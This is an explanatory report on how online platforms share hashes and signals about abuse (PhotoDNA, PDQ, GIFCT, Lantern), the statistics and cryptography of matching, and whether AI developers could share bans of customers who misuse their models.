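# Shared hash and ban lists among online platforms, and whether AI developers could share bans of people who misuse their models

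## Background: shared lists on online platforms and the idea of sharing AI bans

Online platforms keep shared lists to help one another find abuse. When one company finds a terrorist video or a picture of child abuse, it can add a fingerprint of the file to a common database, and other companies can then look for the same file on their own services. Some platforms also share details of accounts that they have linked to abuse. AI developers, the companies that train AI models and offer access to them through an app or a programming interface, have a related problem because some customers use the models for crime, and a customer banned by one developer can go to another. This report examines whether developers could use a similar list to share bans.

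In a hypothetical case, developer A finds that a customer has been preparing to break into company networks by using its model to look for badly protected login pages, write code that steals saved passwords, and draft emails to trick employees. A closes the account, and the next day the same person opens one at developer B. B has no reason to suspect the new customer, although A holds weeks of the person's conversations and the details they gave at sign-up.

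AI developers commonly ban accounts for misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company, which develops the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity in a single year. These were only some of its bans.

A platform ban is a company's decision to stop serving an account, or the person behind it, for breaking the company's terms of service. The company decides by its own standard of proof, without a court ruling, and the ban applies only to its own services. Even there, a banned person may be able to return, because the company can't easily recognise them under a new email address.

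### Content, signals and people

Much of the sharing among platforms relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from a file or a piece of text. If two companies compute the same hash, they know they have the same item without either having to send it to the other.

Suppose A wants to warn other companies about its banned customer. It could add the hash of a malicious program that the customer built to a shared list of content. Any company that finds a file with the same hash can examine the file and decide for itself whether it is malicious, so other companies can notice if A made a mistake.

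A could also share looser clues, such as the web address from which the program fetched its instructions or the email address the person used to sign up. People in the field call such clues signals. The term covers hashes, web addresses, keywords and identifiers (details that point to a particular person or account). A signal is a lead, and the company that receives it still has to find evidence on its own service.

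Or A could add an entry to a shared ban list, telling the others that it has banned this person and why. The entry would record A's conclusion, but the conversations that are the evidence for it would stay with A. B could therefore confirm that the email address on the list matches the one its new customer typed in, but not that the customer did anything wrong.

In practice, a signal differs little from a ban. An email address on a list of signals about network intrusion will look to most people like an accusation. The company that made the entry is the listing member, and a company that checks its own users or content against the list is a receiving member. The receiving member decides whether to treat the entry as a reason to investigate or as enough reason to ban the user.

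### From PhotoDNA to Lantern

Today's shared lists grew out of work on detecting pictures of child sexual abuse. On 15 December 2009, Microsoft gave PhotoDNA, an image-matching technology, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit established by Congress in 1984 that receives reports of online child exploitation from companies and the public. Microsoft Research had created PhotoDNA, and Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, had developed it further. Online services often resize pictures, and earlier kinds of hash could not match a picture after resizing. PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash, which is much the same for similar pictures, and Microsoft (2009) presented this as its advance over the older methods.

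Farid later explained that the aim was only to stop already identified pictures from circulating again, because finding every abusive picture, including new ones, was not technically feasible. Facebook joined in May 2011, announcing that it would use PhotoDNA to search for matches with NCMEC's database (*Facebook and Microsoft battle child porn*, 2011). NCMEC's analysts now review a picture or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list that companies receive, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and companies choose whether to use the list.

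The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and works to get it taken down, began hashing in 2015. The IWF's *All-time hash data* describes a similar routine, in which human assessors grade every picture and a separate team checks their work. The hashes then go to the IWF's member companies and into the British government's Child Abuse Image Database, where they help police investigations. The IWF has also put its PhotoDNA hashes on NCMEC's platform, so that a company can get both sets in one place. It announced the agreement to do this in *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*.

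With both of these lists, a specialist body outside the companies reviews the picture that one company finds before other companies block it. No outside body reviews the evidence when an AI developer bans a customer, so a rival that acted on the ban would be taking the developer's word.

Shared lists next extended to terrorist propaganda. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that started in 2017 with four member companies, runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist images, videos and documents. Member companies can add hashes themselves, under common criteria, and each decides what to do about a match. A hash enters the database "without sharing any user data between companies", according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, so members learn that a file is circulating but nothing about who uploaded it. Anthropic became a member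 in 2025.

Lantern, a programme that began in 2023, covers behaviour as well as content. It is run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group on child safety, and uses ThreatExchange, an information-sharing platform that Meta developed. Participating companies exchange hashes, web addresses and the codewords that offenders use, along with signals about behaviour, including repeated unwanted contact with minors, attempts to draw a child onto another service, demands for money, and accounts engaged in grooming. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* explains that offenders exploit the gaps between platforms, and that no company can deal with the abuse alone because it often runs across several services. Lantern does not enforce anything automatically, and a company that receives a signal has to investigate under its own rules before it acts. Some payment firms also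 take part, but they may only receive signals, not send them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also participates.

So AI developers are already included in these arrangements. They can also obtain NCMEC's hashes of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for matching and reporting, according to *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026). But these hashes don't help B deal with a customer who breaks into networks, and Lantern's signals concern only child exploitation. As of December 2026, no AI developers appear to have publicly announced a shared ban list. The nearest thing to one is a March 2025 agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes "potential threat actors" among its examples.

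### The argument for sharing bans

A misuse actor is a person or group that a developer has found using its models for serious harm. The case for a shared list of misuse actors has three premises: these actors move between developers, one developer's ban does not apply at another, and a warning would let the second developer act sooner.

There is decent public evidence that people who misuse AI models use more than one provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions "A2Z", a covert influence operation that OpenAI had shut down in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service that was linked to the actor behind A2Z. OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware, and had asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm that they did so.

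None of these examples quite matches the hypothetical case, in which a person moves to developer B because developer A banned them. Some people use two models for different steps of a job, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether A2Z did this or switched models after a ban. The difference may not matter much for a warning, since B would want to know either way. It does matter for what A's ban achieves, because a person who already has accounts with both developers loses only some of their tools when A bans them.

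One AI developer's ban does not bind another, almost by definition, because the second developer never agreed to it and will usually not hear of it. That alone doesn't rule out sharing bans, since entries in GIFCT's database and in Lantern don't bind the members that receive them either. These precedents support sharing a ban as a warning, but a list that obliged one developer to enforce another's bans would be new.

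Bans also can't stop people from misusing models they run on their own machines, because there is no account to close and no company that could act on a warning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use the model to plan an influence operation against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it, as part of a much larger effort that ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, locally.

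Information from other companies helps a developer recognise an actor, sometimes from a single identifier. OpenAI could connect A2Z with the later operation because Anthropic had published a detailed report, for which OpenAI thanked it. In another OpenAI case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to outside reporting, had also been used to send phishing messages.

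Publication is slow, however, and a report that comes out months later will not do much against a person who opens an account at B the day after being banned elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) appeared in September and covers activity that Anthropic disrupted as far back as December 2025. In one intrusion it describes, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic hopes the findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns, and it also passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

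The practitioners in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), who deal with online abuse, wanted platforms to share signals in real time, and one complained that many companies were working on the problem but not together. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where the leading developers would pool threat intelligence, so that each could see the attack patterns and vulnerabilities the others had observed.

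But A can describe how the intrusions worked without naming or accusing anyone, and B can then look for anybody who tries the same thing. The added benefit of a ban list is that B could recognise a particular person before they have done anything at B. This would plausibly save time, but the support for it comes from episodes like A2Z rather than from measurements of how much earlier a developer acts when it gets a name.

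### When the first company is wrong

A's customer could instead have been a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their networks and report the weak points, and the conversations could look much the same. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. It tries to judge these by patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges, but a developer in this position will still sometimes ban the wrong person. At present the ban applies only at A, and the tester can take the work to B. With a shared ban list, B and every other member may have received the accusation before the tester gets there.

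As a hypothetical example, if three developers each wrongly ban one honest tester in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, a tester who uses all three has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being banned by all of them. If every developer copies the others' bans, one mistake is enough to ban the tester everywhere, and the chance rises to about three in a thousand. Real mistakes are related, because a request that alarms one developer will often alarm another, so the true gap is smaller, although copying can only make a complete lockout more likely.

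An entry can also name the wrong party. Anthropic describes a set of intrusions in which criminals stole a company's keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who listed the key's owner for that misuse would have listed the victim of the theft instead of the criminals.

Lantern guards against such errors by having the receiving company investigate before it acts. This works when the company has evidence to examine. If an account has been approaching children on B's service, B can read its messages. But the customer in the invented case signed up this morning and has typed nothing. B can watch the account closely and wait, which protects the honest tester but gives the intruder some hours or days of use, or it can refuse service based only on A's warning. A warning would save B the most time on that first day, when B has no evidence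 of its own to check it against.

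## How a match is made: fingerprints of files and identifiers of people

One platform's warning helps another only if the second can connect it to the right account. To match a file, the second platform checks whether it is identical or nearly identical to one on the shared list. To match a person, it checks whether an email address, phone number or other detail in its own records is also on the list. Companies use hashes for both, but errors in matching pictures come from the matching method itself, while errors in matching people come mostly from the way people share, lose and replace their details.

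### Exact hashes

An exact hash recognises only one particular file. The common methods are MD5 and SHA-256. Both cut the file into blocks, mix each block into a running result through a fixed series of arithmetic steps, and output the result when the file ends. MD5 outputs 128 bits (a bit is a 0 or 1) and SHA-256 outputs 256, however long the file is. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* explains that 32 bytes of SHA-256 output can represent terabytes of data.

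Any change to the file, however small, gives an unrelated hash. MD5 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into

9e107d9d372bb6826bd81d3542a419d6

and the same sentence with a full stop at the end into

e4d909c290d0fb1ca068ffaddf22cbd0

Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. They want it because if similar inputs gave similar hashes, someone could work towards an unknown input by small steps. Since 2004, researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, but companies still use MD5 to recognise known files. The 2024 uploads to Lantern included 68,747 MD5 hashes of videos, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

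Exact hashes are quick to look up, but they miss the compressed and resized copies that PhotoDNA can match. They are also of limited use against the customer in the hypothetical case, because a model asked twice for the same phishing email will usually write two different emails, and their hashes will not match.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash keeps the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture and discards the detail. One example is PDQ, whose workings are public. Facebook, now Meta, released it in August 2019 with the announcement *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019).

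The documentation of an independent implementation, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), describes the steps. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to greyscale, smooths it and shrinks it again to 64 by 64. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine. The program keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns and finds their median. It builds a 256-bit hash by writing a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others. It also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100. Meta recommends discarding hashes that score below 50, because a nearly blank picture has too little pattern to identify it.

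A program compares two PDQ hashes by counting how many of their 256 bits differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Under Meta's published threshold, two pictures match if this distance is 31 or less.

The documentation of another implementation on pkg.go.dev prints a real PDQ hash, which begins e77b19ca53994662 and ends 56ccc6c6. Each character stands for four bits. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone saves the picture again at lower quality and the copy's hash differs in three places:

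| Part of the hash | Original | Copy | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters 1 to 4 | e77b = 1110 0111 0111 1011 | e75b = 1110 0111 0101 1011 | 1 |
| Characters 13 to 16 | 4662 = 0100 0110 0110 0010 | 4663 = 0100 0110 0110 0011 | 1 |
| Characters 61 to 64 | c6c6 = 1100 0110 1100 0110 | c6c5 = 1100 0110 1100 0101 | 2 |

The distance is 4, well under 31, so the pictures match. Exact hashes of the two files would have shown no similarity.

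Each bit has about an even chance of differing between unrelated pictures, so about 128 should differ. McKeown and Buchanan checked this on about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022). The average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation was about 8, so the threshold of 31 is almost twelve standard deviations below the average. The closest pair was 10 bits apart, which would count as a match. It may have been two versions of one photograph, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates.

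Searching for near matches takes more work than looking up an exact string, but an index can reduce that work. If a program cuts each PDQ hash into 32 blocks of 8 bits, two hashes that differ in at most 31 places must have at least one identical block in the same position. The program can therefore look up each block exactly and compare in full only the hashes that share one. An index of this general kind cut search times by about a third in tests reported in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019).

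PhotoDNA, the older method, produces numbers instead of single bits. Microsoft has not published the full algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps from public information. The program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically. This gives four numbers per square, each from 0 to 255, and 144 numbers in all.

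The usual way to compare two PhotoDNA hashes is to take the difference between each pair of numbers, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. If each of the 144 pairs differs by 12, the distance is 144. Steinebach knew of no official threshold and suggested a value between 150 and 175.

### How often picture matching fails

A matching system can miss a copy or match two different pictures. Raising the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second.

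PDQ handles ordinary processing well. In McKeown and Buchanan's test on 250,000 pictures, heavy JPEG compression changed the hash by 2 bits on average, enlargement by 6 and reduction to a small thumbnail by 18. A modest watermark changed it by 26, which is close to the limit for a match. Dalins and colleagues, who included members of the Australian Federal Police, tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from real investigations. With a threshold of 30, it recognised 99.96% of copies they had converted to another file format, but missed just over half of those to which they had added a large opaque logo.

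Tougher edits lower the figure further. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), PDQ matched about half of the altered copies across a wide range of attacks, with the threshold set to keep false matches rare. The researchers chose those edits to strain the methods, so the result is not an estimate of how many copies a platform normally misses.

The published figures for PhotoDNA disagree much more. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) reports private, large-scale testing that suggested a false positive rate of about 1 in 50 billion when nobody is trying to fool the system. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, trace the same number to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain where the number came from.

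The researchers ran their own test on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, comparing every picture with every other. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA wrongly matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the copies the researchers had identified. Raising the threshold to 175 increased the false matches to 32 pairs and reduced the missed copies to 17.8%. They found no false matches in a separate set of pictures without people.

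Steinebach had found over 98% of recompressed copies at the same thresholds. Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a copy. Steinebach altered the pictures by machine, whereas Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted separate shots of a person in a very similar pose, whose fingerprints are less likely to match.

The false positive rate also depends on whether one counts pictures or comparisons. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give 0.001% at the stricter threshold, because 2 of the roughly 200,000 pictures were in a false match. But their test compared about 20 billion pairs, so the rate per comparison was one in 20 billion. The famous figure is not far from that rate if it refers to comparisons, but it is very far from 0.001% if it refers to pictures, as a 2008 requirement they quote suggests.

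A platform needs to know how often an innocent upload will match something on its list. If the list has one million hashes, the platform compares every upload with all of them. At the rates in the face test, an innocent picture would match by mistake about once in 20,000 uploads at a threshold of 150, and about once in 640 at 175. These numbers are rough, and probably too high for uploads in general, because the first is based on a single pair of photographs and both apply only to faces. Still, an error rate that seems negligible for one comparison can produce many false matches for moderators to review.

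Regulators have begun to take this trade-off into account. In May 2026 Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* calls for more human review where a service sets its matching to catch as many copies as possible, or uses unverified hashes.

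### Hashing an email address

An email address is text, so a company can hash it as it would a file. Suppose A lists the hash of j.smith@example.com. B hashes each customer's address and looks for the same hash. If a customer signed up as j.smyth@example.com, the avalanche effect makes the hash look completely different, and B cannot tell that the two addresses differ by only one letter.

Losing near matches in this way does less harm with addresses than it would with pictures. Two pictures whose hashes differ by a few bits are usually the same picture, but similar addresses, such as j.smith and j.smyth, usually belong to different people, so matching them would wrongly flag a great many people.

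Matching can also fail because the same address can be written in several ways. J.Smith@Example.com normally reaches the same mailbox as j.smith@example.com but has a different hash, and a stray space at the end changes the hash again. Members of a shared list therefore have to put every address into the same standard form before hashing it, for example by removing spaces and capitals. Phone numbers need a rule too, because 020 7946 0018 and +44 20 7946 0018 are the same London number. But email providers differ in which spellings they deliver to one mailbox, so a rule that suits one provider may falsely match two customers of another.

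### Why a hashed identifier is still personal

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, says hashed identifiers are not anonymous, although companies sometimes describe them that way. Its *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) gives the example of the fictional phone number 123-456-7890, whose hash is 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130. Everyone who hashes that number in the same way gets the same string, even though it looks random.

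That makes it possible to reverse the hash by guessing. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds, and a modern graphics card is faster. Someone who expects to do this often can save the results, which take up 160 gigabytes at 16 bytes per MD5 hash, and then immediately look up the phone number behind any hash on the list.

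There are far too many possible email addresses to try them all, but someone trying to reverse a hash can instead try the vast numbers of real addresses in marketing lists and leaked databases. A company that already has a person's address only has to hash it and compare the two hashes. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. According to the complaint, Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used the information to target advertisements at them.

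When company A shares a hashed ban list, company B hashes its own customers' addresses to find out which of them A has banned, so the hash cannot hide a listed customer from B. At most, it can hide listed people who are not B's customers, and a plain hash does even that poorly. Because a hash can still be matched to a person, hashing alone does not take an identifier outside data protection law.

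### Keyed hashes and private set intersection

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody can test a guess without the key. If all members of a list share one key, a thief who copies the list but not the key can do very little with it. However, any member can still use the key to test all the phone numbers in ten seconds.

The members could instead leave the key with the organisation that runs the list. B would send this operator an identifier and get back the keyed hash. The operator could count the requests and cut off a member that asked about far more people than it has customers. In the simplest version, however, the operator sees the identifiers of all B's customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Cryptography can prevent this by letting B disguise each identifier before sending it and remove the disguise from the answer. Even then, if the key leaks,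 the whole list is open to guessing again, and the operator cannot issue a new version unless someone has kept the original identifiers.

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. One version uses the fact that raising a number to one power and then to another gives the same result in either order. Each company picks a secret power. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, which makes it hard to work backwards.

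In a small example, the number 5 stands for an email address, A's secret power is 3, B's is 7, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. A raises 5 to the power 3, which gives 125 and leaves 10. B raises 10 to the power 7, which leaves 14. If B goes first, B raises 5 to the power 7, which leaves 17, and A raises 17 to the power 3, which also leaves 14. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can find the secret powers by trying each possibility.

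To compare their lists, A raises every identifier it has banned to its secret power and sends the results to B, which raises them to its own secret power. B then raises its customers' identifiers to its power and sends them to A, which raises them to A's power and returns them in the same order. B now has both lists raised to both powers. If a number appears in both, B knows which customer it belongs to because A kept the order. B cannot read the other entries on A's list, and A cannot read B's customer list.

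In this version, each company still learns how many entries the other has. B could also add non-customers to its list, such as a journalist or a competitor's staff, and find out whether A has banned them. A limit on the number of entries makes this harder in bulk, but does not stop B from checking a few people.

Neither method protects a person who appears on both lists, because B still learns that A has banned them, just as it would from a plain list of addresses. They do reduce how much the companies reveal about everyone else, which is useful when most of B's customers will never appear on any list.

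### Which identifier to match

The choice of identifier often matters more than the cryptography. A good identifier would stay with a person for years and belong to nobody else, but none of the usual candidates fully meets both conditions.

| Identifier | How long it usually stays with a person | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Often years, though many people have several | Usually nobody, but colleagues may share an office address, and some organisations reissue old ones |
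| Phone number | Often years | Family or colleagues, and later a stranger, because phone companies reissue numbers |
| Payment card | Typically a few years, until the bank replaces it | Relatives, employees with a company card, or a thief |
| Device | As long as the person keeps it | A household, the users of a library computer, or a later owner |
| Network address | From minutes to years | A household, a whole office, or many customers of a mobile network |
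| Verified identity document | Often up to ten years | Normally nobody, unless someone steals or copies it |

An identity document is the strongest identifier, but asking every customer for one would be a heavy demand just to make a ban list work. A network address takes no effort to collect but is the weakest identifier, because many people can share one, and a ban on one student could put a whole university under suspicion. Email addresses and payment cards fall in between, and an online service often has them already. People can change most of these details, though some are much easier to change than others, so a list will always miss some of the people on it.

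Business customers make this harder for AI developers. A company that builds an app on a developer's model may have a single account but thousands of users. If one of those users misuses the app, the identifiers the developer holds, such as the billing card, belong to the company. Listing those identifiers would accuse the company and could cut off all its other users.

### Why many matches may be wrong

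Even a small error rate causes trouble when very few customers are on the list. Suppose B has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to listed actors, and that matching finds 60% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other accounts. These figures are illustrative.

B would correctly flag 600 accounts. It would also wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 9,999,000 innocent accounts, or 0.01%. Even with that low error rate, only 37.5% of its roughly 1,600 hits would be right.

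In general, if a share p of accounts belongs to listed actors, the system finds a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of hits that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The result is sensitive to all three numbers. These are illustrative too:

| Change to the example | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | about 1,000 | 37.5% |
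| Only 1 in 100,000 other accounts matches by mistake | 600 | about 100 | 86% |
| Only 100 accounts belong to listed actors | 60 | about 1,000 | 6% |
| Two identifiers must match, with unrelated errors | 360 | about 0.1 | over 99.9% |

The chance that two different email addresses share a SHA-256 hash is so small that a company can ignore it. Almost all false matches between exact hashes would come from causes such as reissued phone numbers, family cards and office networks, so a longer hash would not reduce these errors.

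Even a correct hit in this calculation can point to an innocent customer. If A had wrongly banned 5% of the people it listed, 30 of the 600 correct hits would be false accusations, and the share of all hits that pointed to someone who had misused a model would fall to about 36%.

Results can be better when the companies choose the entries carefully. In a pilot among Lantern participants, one platform noticed that offenders kept directing people to particular usernames on another service. It sent that service the usernames it had confirmed, and the service investigated them and took action on 73.5%. The first platform already had good reason to think those accounts existed there and were involved in abuse, whereas a company that checks all its customers against a general list starts with much weaker evidence about each of them.

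Platforms can also reduce false hits by requiring more than one match before flagging an account. In 2021, Apple proposed checking iCloud photographs against hashes of known abuse images. Its engineers said in public presentations that the system would flag an account only after around 30 matches, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. Apple later withdrew the proposal after criticism over privacy and security.

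For accounts, the last row of the table shows that false hits almost disappear, but B finds only 360 of the 1,000 actors instead of 600. False hits fall this much only if the errors are unrelated, and often they aren't. Two people who live together may share a payment card, a computer and a network address, and if A bans one of them, all three identifiers will match the other.

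## What may be listed and what happens after a match

A match shows only that something on a company's service also appears on a shared list. The consequences depend on what members may put on the list and on what a company must do before it acts. GIFCT's database of terrorist material and the Tech Coalition's programme on child exploitation, Lantern, have rules on both.

### A video in GIFCT's database

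Suppose a GIFCT member company finds a video in which a terrorist group celebrates a bombing. The company computes the video's hash and checks the content against GIFCT's taxonomy, the criteria for what may go into the database. If the video qualifies, the company uploads the hash with labels that identify details such as the group that made the video and the type of behaviour in it.

Some weeks later, a user uploads the same video to a second member's platform. The platform computes the hash, finds it in the database and flags the video for a human reviewer. In the process GIFCT describes, the platform confirms the match and acts under its own policies. One platform might delete the video, while another might leave it up because it is part of a news report.

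Adding a hash does not trigger any action on other members' platforms. But GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes, so a company could presumably program its own system to delete every match without review.

Only member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, although GIFCT can also create hashes for it. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that have connected to the database or are connecting to it, and they mostly deal with material that users post. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 but is not on that list.

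### From a sanctions list to types of behaviour

At first, the database included only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. A member had to establish who had made an image or video, but not whether the group was terrorist, because the UN had already decided that.

The list did not cover the man who live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, because he belonged to neither organisation. GIFCT widened the taxonomy that year to include attackers' footage of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda, and web addresses that lead to such material.

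Members can now label a hash with a group on the UN list, a type of behaviour or a particular attack. At the end of 2025, about 92% of hashes had a behavioural label, in these proportions:

| Behavioural label | Share of hashes with a behavioural label |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threats | 2.07% |

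GIFCT hopes that the wider taxonomy will help to correct a bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism work, but it also requires members to use more judgement. People can usually agree on whether a video gives instructions for making a bomb, but they may well disagree about whether a song glorifies a bombing. GIFCT tries to limit such disputes by restricting the database to severe material from terrorists and violent extremists, with thresholds on which its members broadly agree.

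At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. There are roughly six hashes per item, probably because people post altered copies and members use more than one hashing method. Material from the Christchurch attacker accounts for 90,772 hashes, and material from a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, for 119,764.

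Members added about 123,500 hashes during 2025. But GIFCT (2025) had already counted about 408,000 distinct items a year earlier, so most of the new hashes were probably further versions of known material, unless removals offset the new items.

Members can also record whether they agree with a hash's labels and whether it belongs in the database. At the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes (roughly 48,000) had any such feedback, the same share as a year before, and nearly all of it was positive. Though large, this sample is weak evidence about the other 98%, because members choose which hashes to comment on, and a reviewer who disagrees with a label can leave the video up without recording the disagreement.

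### The Digital Footprint Incident

In September 2025, GIFCT introduced an alert called the Digital Footprint Incident (GIFCT, 2025). It applies when a perpetrator or accomplice had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack, so there is no footage to hash. The alert is part of GIFCT's Incident Response Framework, the procedure for warning members after an attack. According to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*, it should help members discover the tactics that attackers use on their platforms. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists eight of these alerts up to November 2026, seven of them in 2026.

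The Digital Footprint Incident alert shifts GIFCT's focus from content towards people, because it concerns an attacker and what they did online. It is unclear how much members learn about the attacker's accounts. After any alert in the framework, GIFCT sends members a bulletin on the attack and the ideology behind it, with "actionable information for moderation and investigation teams" where that applies. This could include usernames, but GIFCT has not publicly described any exchange of account details under this alert. Hash sharing falls under a separate alert for attacks that the perpetrator filmed, and GIFCT's Operating Board has to approve that alert.

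An attack would be public knowledge, so if members did exchange the attacker's usernames, they would not have to take one company's word for the accusation, as they would with an AI developer's ban. The case against the attacker's accomplices and online contacts would be less clear, since a person can talk to an attacker online without knowing of any plan.

GIFCT may go further in this direction. In 2025 it brought together investigators from member companies, who found that extremists split their activities among platforms, so each company sees only part of them. Gilmour (2026), in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, reports that the group wanted GIFCT to keep looking for suitable ways to share signals other than hashes, with safeguards and advice from human rights specialists. GIFCT used the group's findings to write a new non-disclosure agreement to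 prepare for such sharing.

### An account in Lantern

Lantern's members already share details about people. In one case, the live-streaming service Twitch reported suspected child exploitation to NCMEC and shared signals about it through Lantern. The signals led Meta to the Facebook account of a man in Britain who appeared to be forcing several boys to make abuse material. Meta then found an Instagram account on which he seemed to pose as a teenage girl, and sent its own findings to NCMEC. British police later confirmed his arrest. When the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* described the case, he was on bail and the investigation was still open.

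Meta used Twitch's signals to decide where to look, and found the evidence on its own services. This is how Lantern is supposed to work. A company that detects abuse first acts on its own platform and reports any crime to the authorities. It then uploads signals, and other companies choose the ones that may help them. They review what they find using those signals, act under their own policies, and report back on how useful the signals were.

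A company may share a signal only if it meets five conditions, which the Tech Coalition sets out as follows:

1. The law, including privacy law, permits the sharing.
2. The sharing complies with Lantern's legal agreement.
3. The signal relates to a violation of platform rules against online child sexual exploitation and abuse.
4. The sharing is consistent with public terms of service and privacy policies.
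5. The signal is necessary and proportionate for dealing with the possible violation.

The third condition limits the subject, so a company could not use Lantern to warn others about an ordinary fraudster, however sure it was of the fraud. The fifth requires the company to decide how much to share. If a username is enough to find an offender on another service, for example, adding a date of birth would be hard to justify.

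The company must also give each signal at least one tag from Lantern's taxonomy, state how severe the violation is, and confirm whether it has reviewed the material. Some tags describe material and others describe people, such as "CSAM distributor", which means an adult who shares or promotes child sexual abuse material. In 2025, the Tech Coalition added stricter rules for signals about minors who commit abuse. A company must take extra care over the grounds for sharing such a signal and give it a special tag, and the Tech Coalition helps limit it to the company directly concerned.

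### Files, accounts and prompts

The Tech Coalition distinguishes content-based signals, which are hashes and web addresses of abusive material, from incident-based signals, which are details of accounts involved in abusive behaviour. Incident-based signals typically include usernames and email addresses, but can also include names, dates of birth and gender, according to the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023), a study that the Tech Coalition commissioned from the consultancy BSR.

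The mix changed sharply between 2024 and 2025:

| Signals uploaded to Lantern | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 (48%) | 574,702 (58%) |
| Hashes | 101,285 (34%) | 369,230 (38%) |
| Account details | 52,761 (18%) | 6,941 (0.7%) |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 (0.1%) | 32,729 (3%) |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 |

A reviewer can open a file that matches a shared hash, but an account that matches a shared username may contain no evidence of abuse. If the receiving company finds none, it cannot tell whether the company that shared the username made a mistake or the person has committed abuse only on other platforms.

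Content-based signals can also be less certain than they look. In 2024, most web addresses in Lantern had only a general tag for child abuse material. The Tech Coalition suggests that companies may have found the links in advertisements or discussions and uploaded them without opening them. According to its 2025 report, signals must be reviewed manually before they go into Lantern, but a person who reviews only an advertisement learns something about the link without seeing the page itself.

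Prompts are particularly relevant to AI developers. A developer can check a shared prompt much as a platform checks a file, by searching its own logs for the same text and reading the conversation around it. An exact search would miss an offender who worded the request differently. Lantern's figures combine prompts with ordinary keywords, so it is unclear how many of the 32,729 were prompts.
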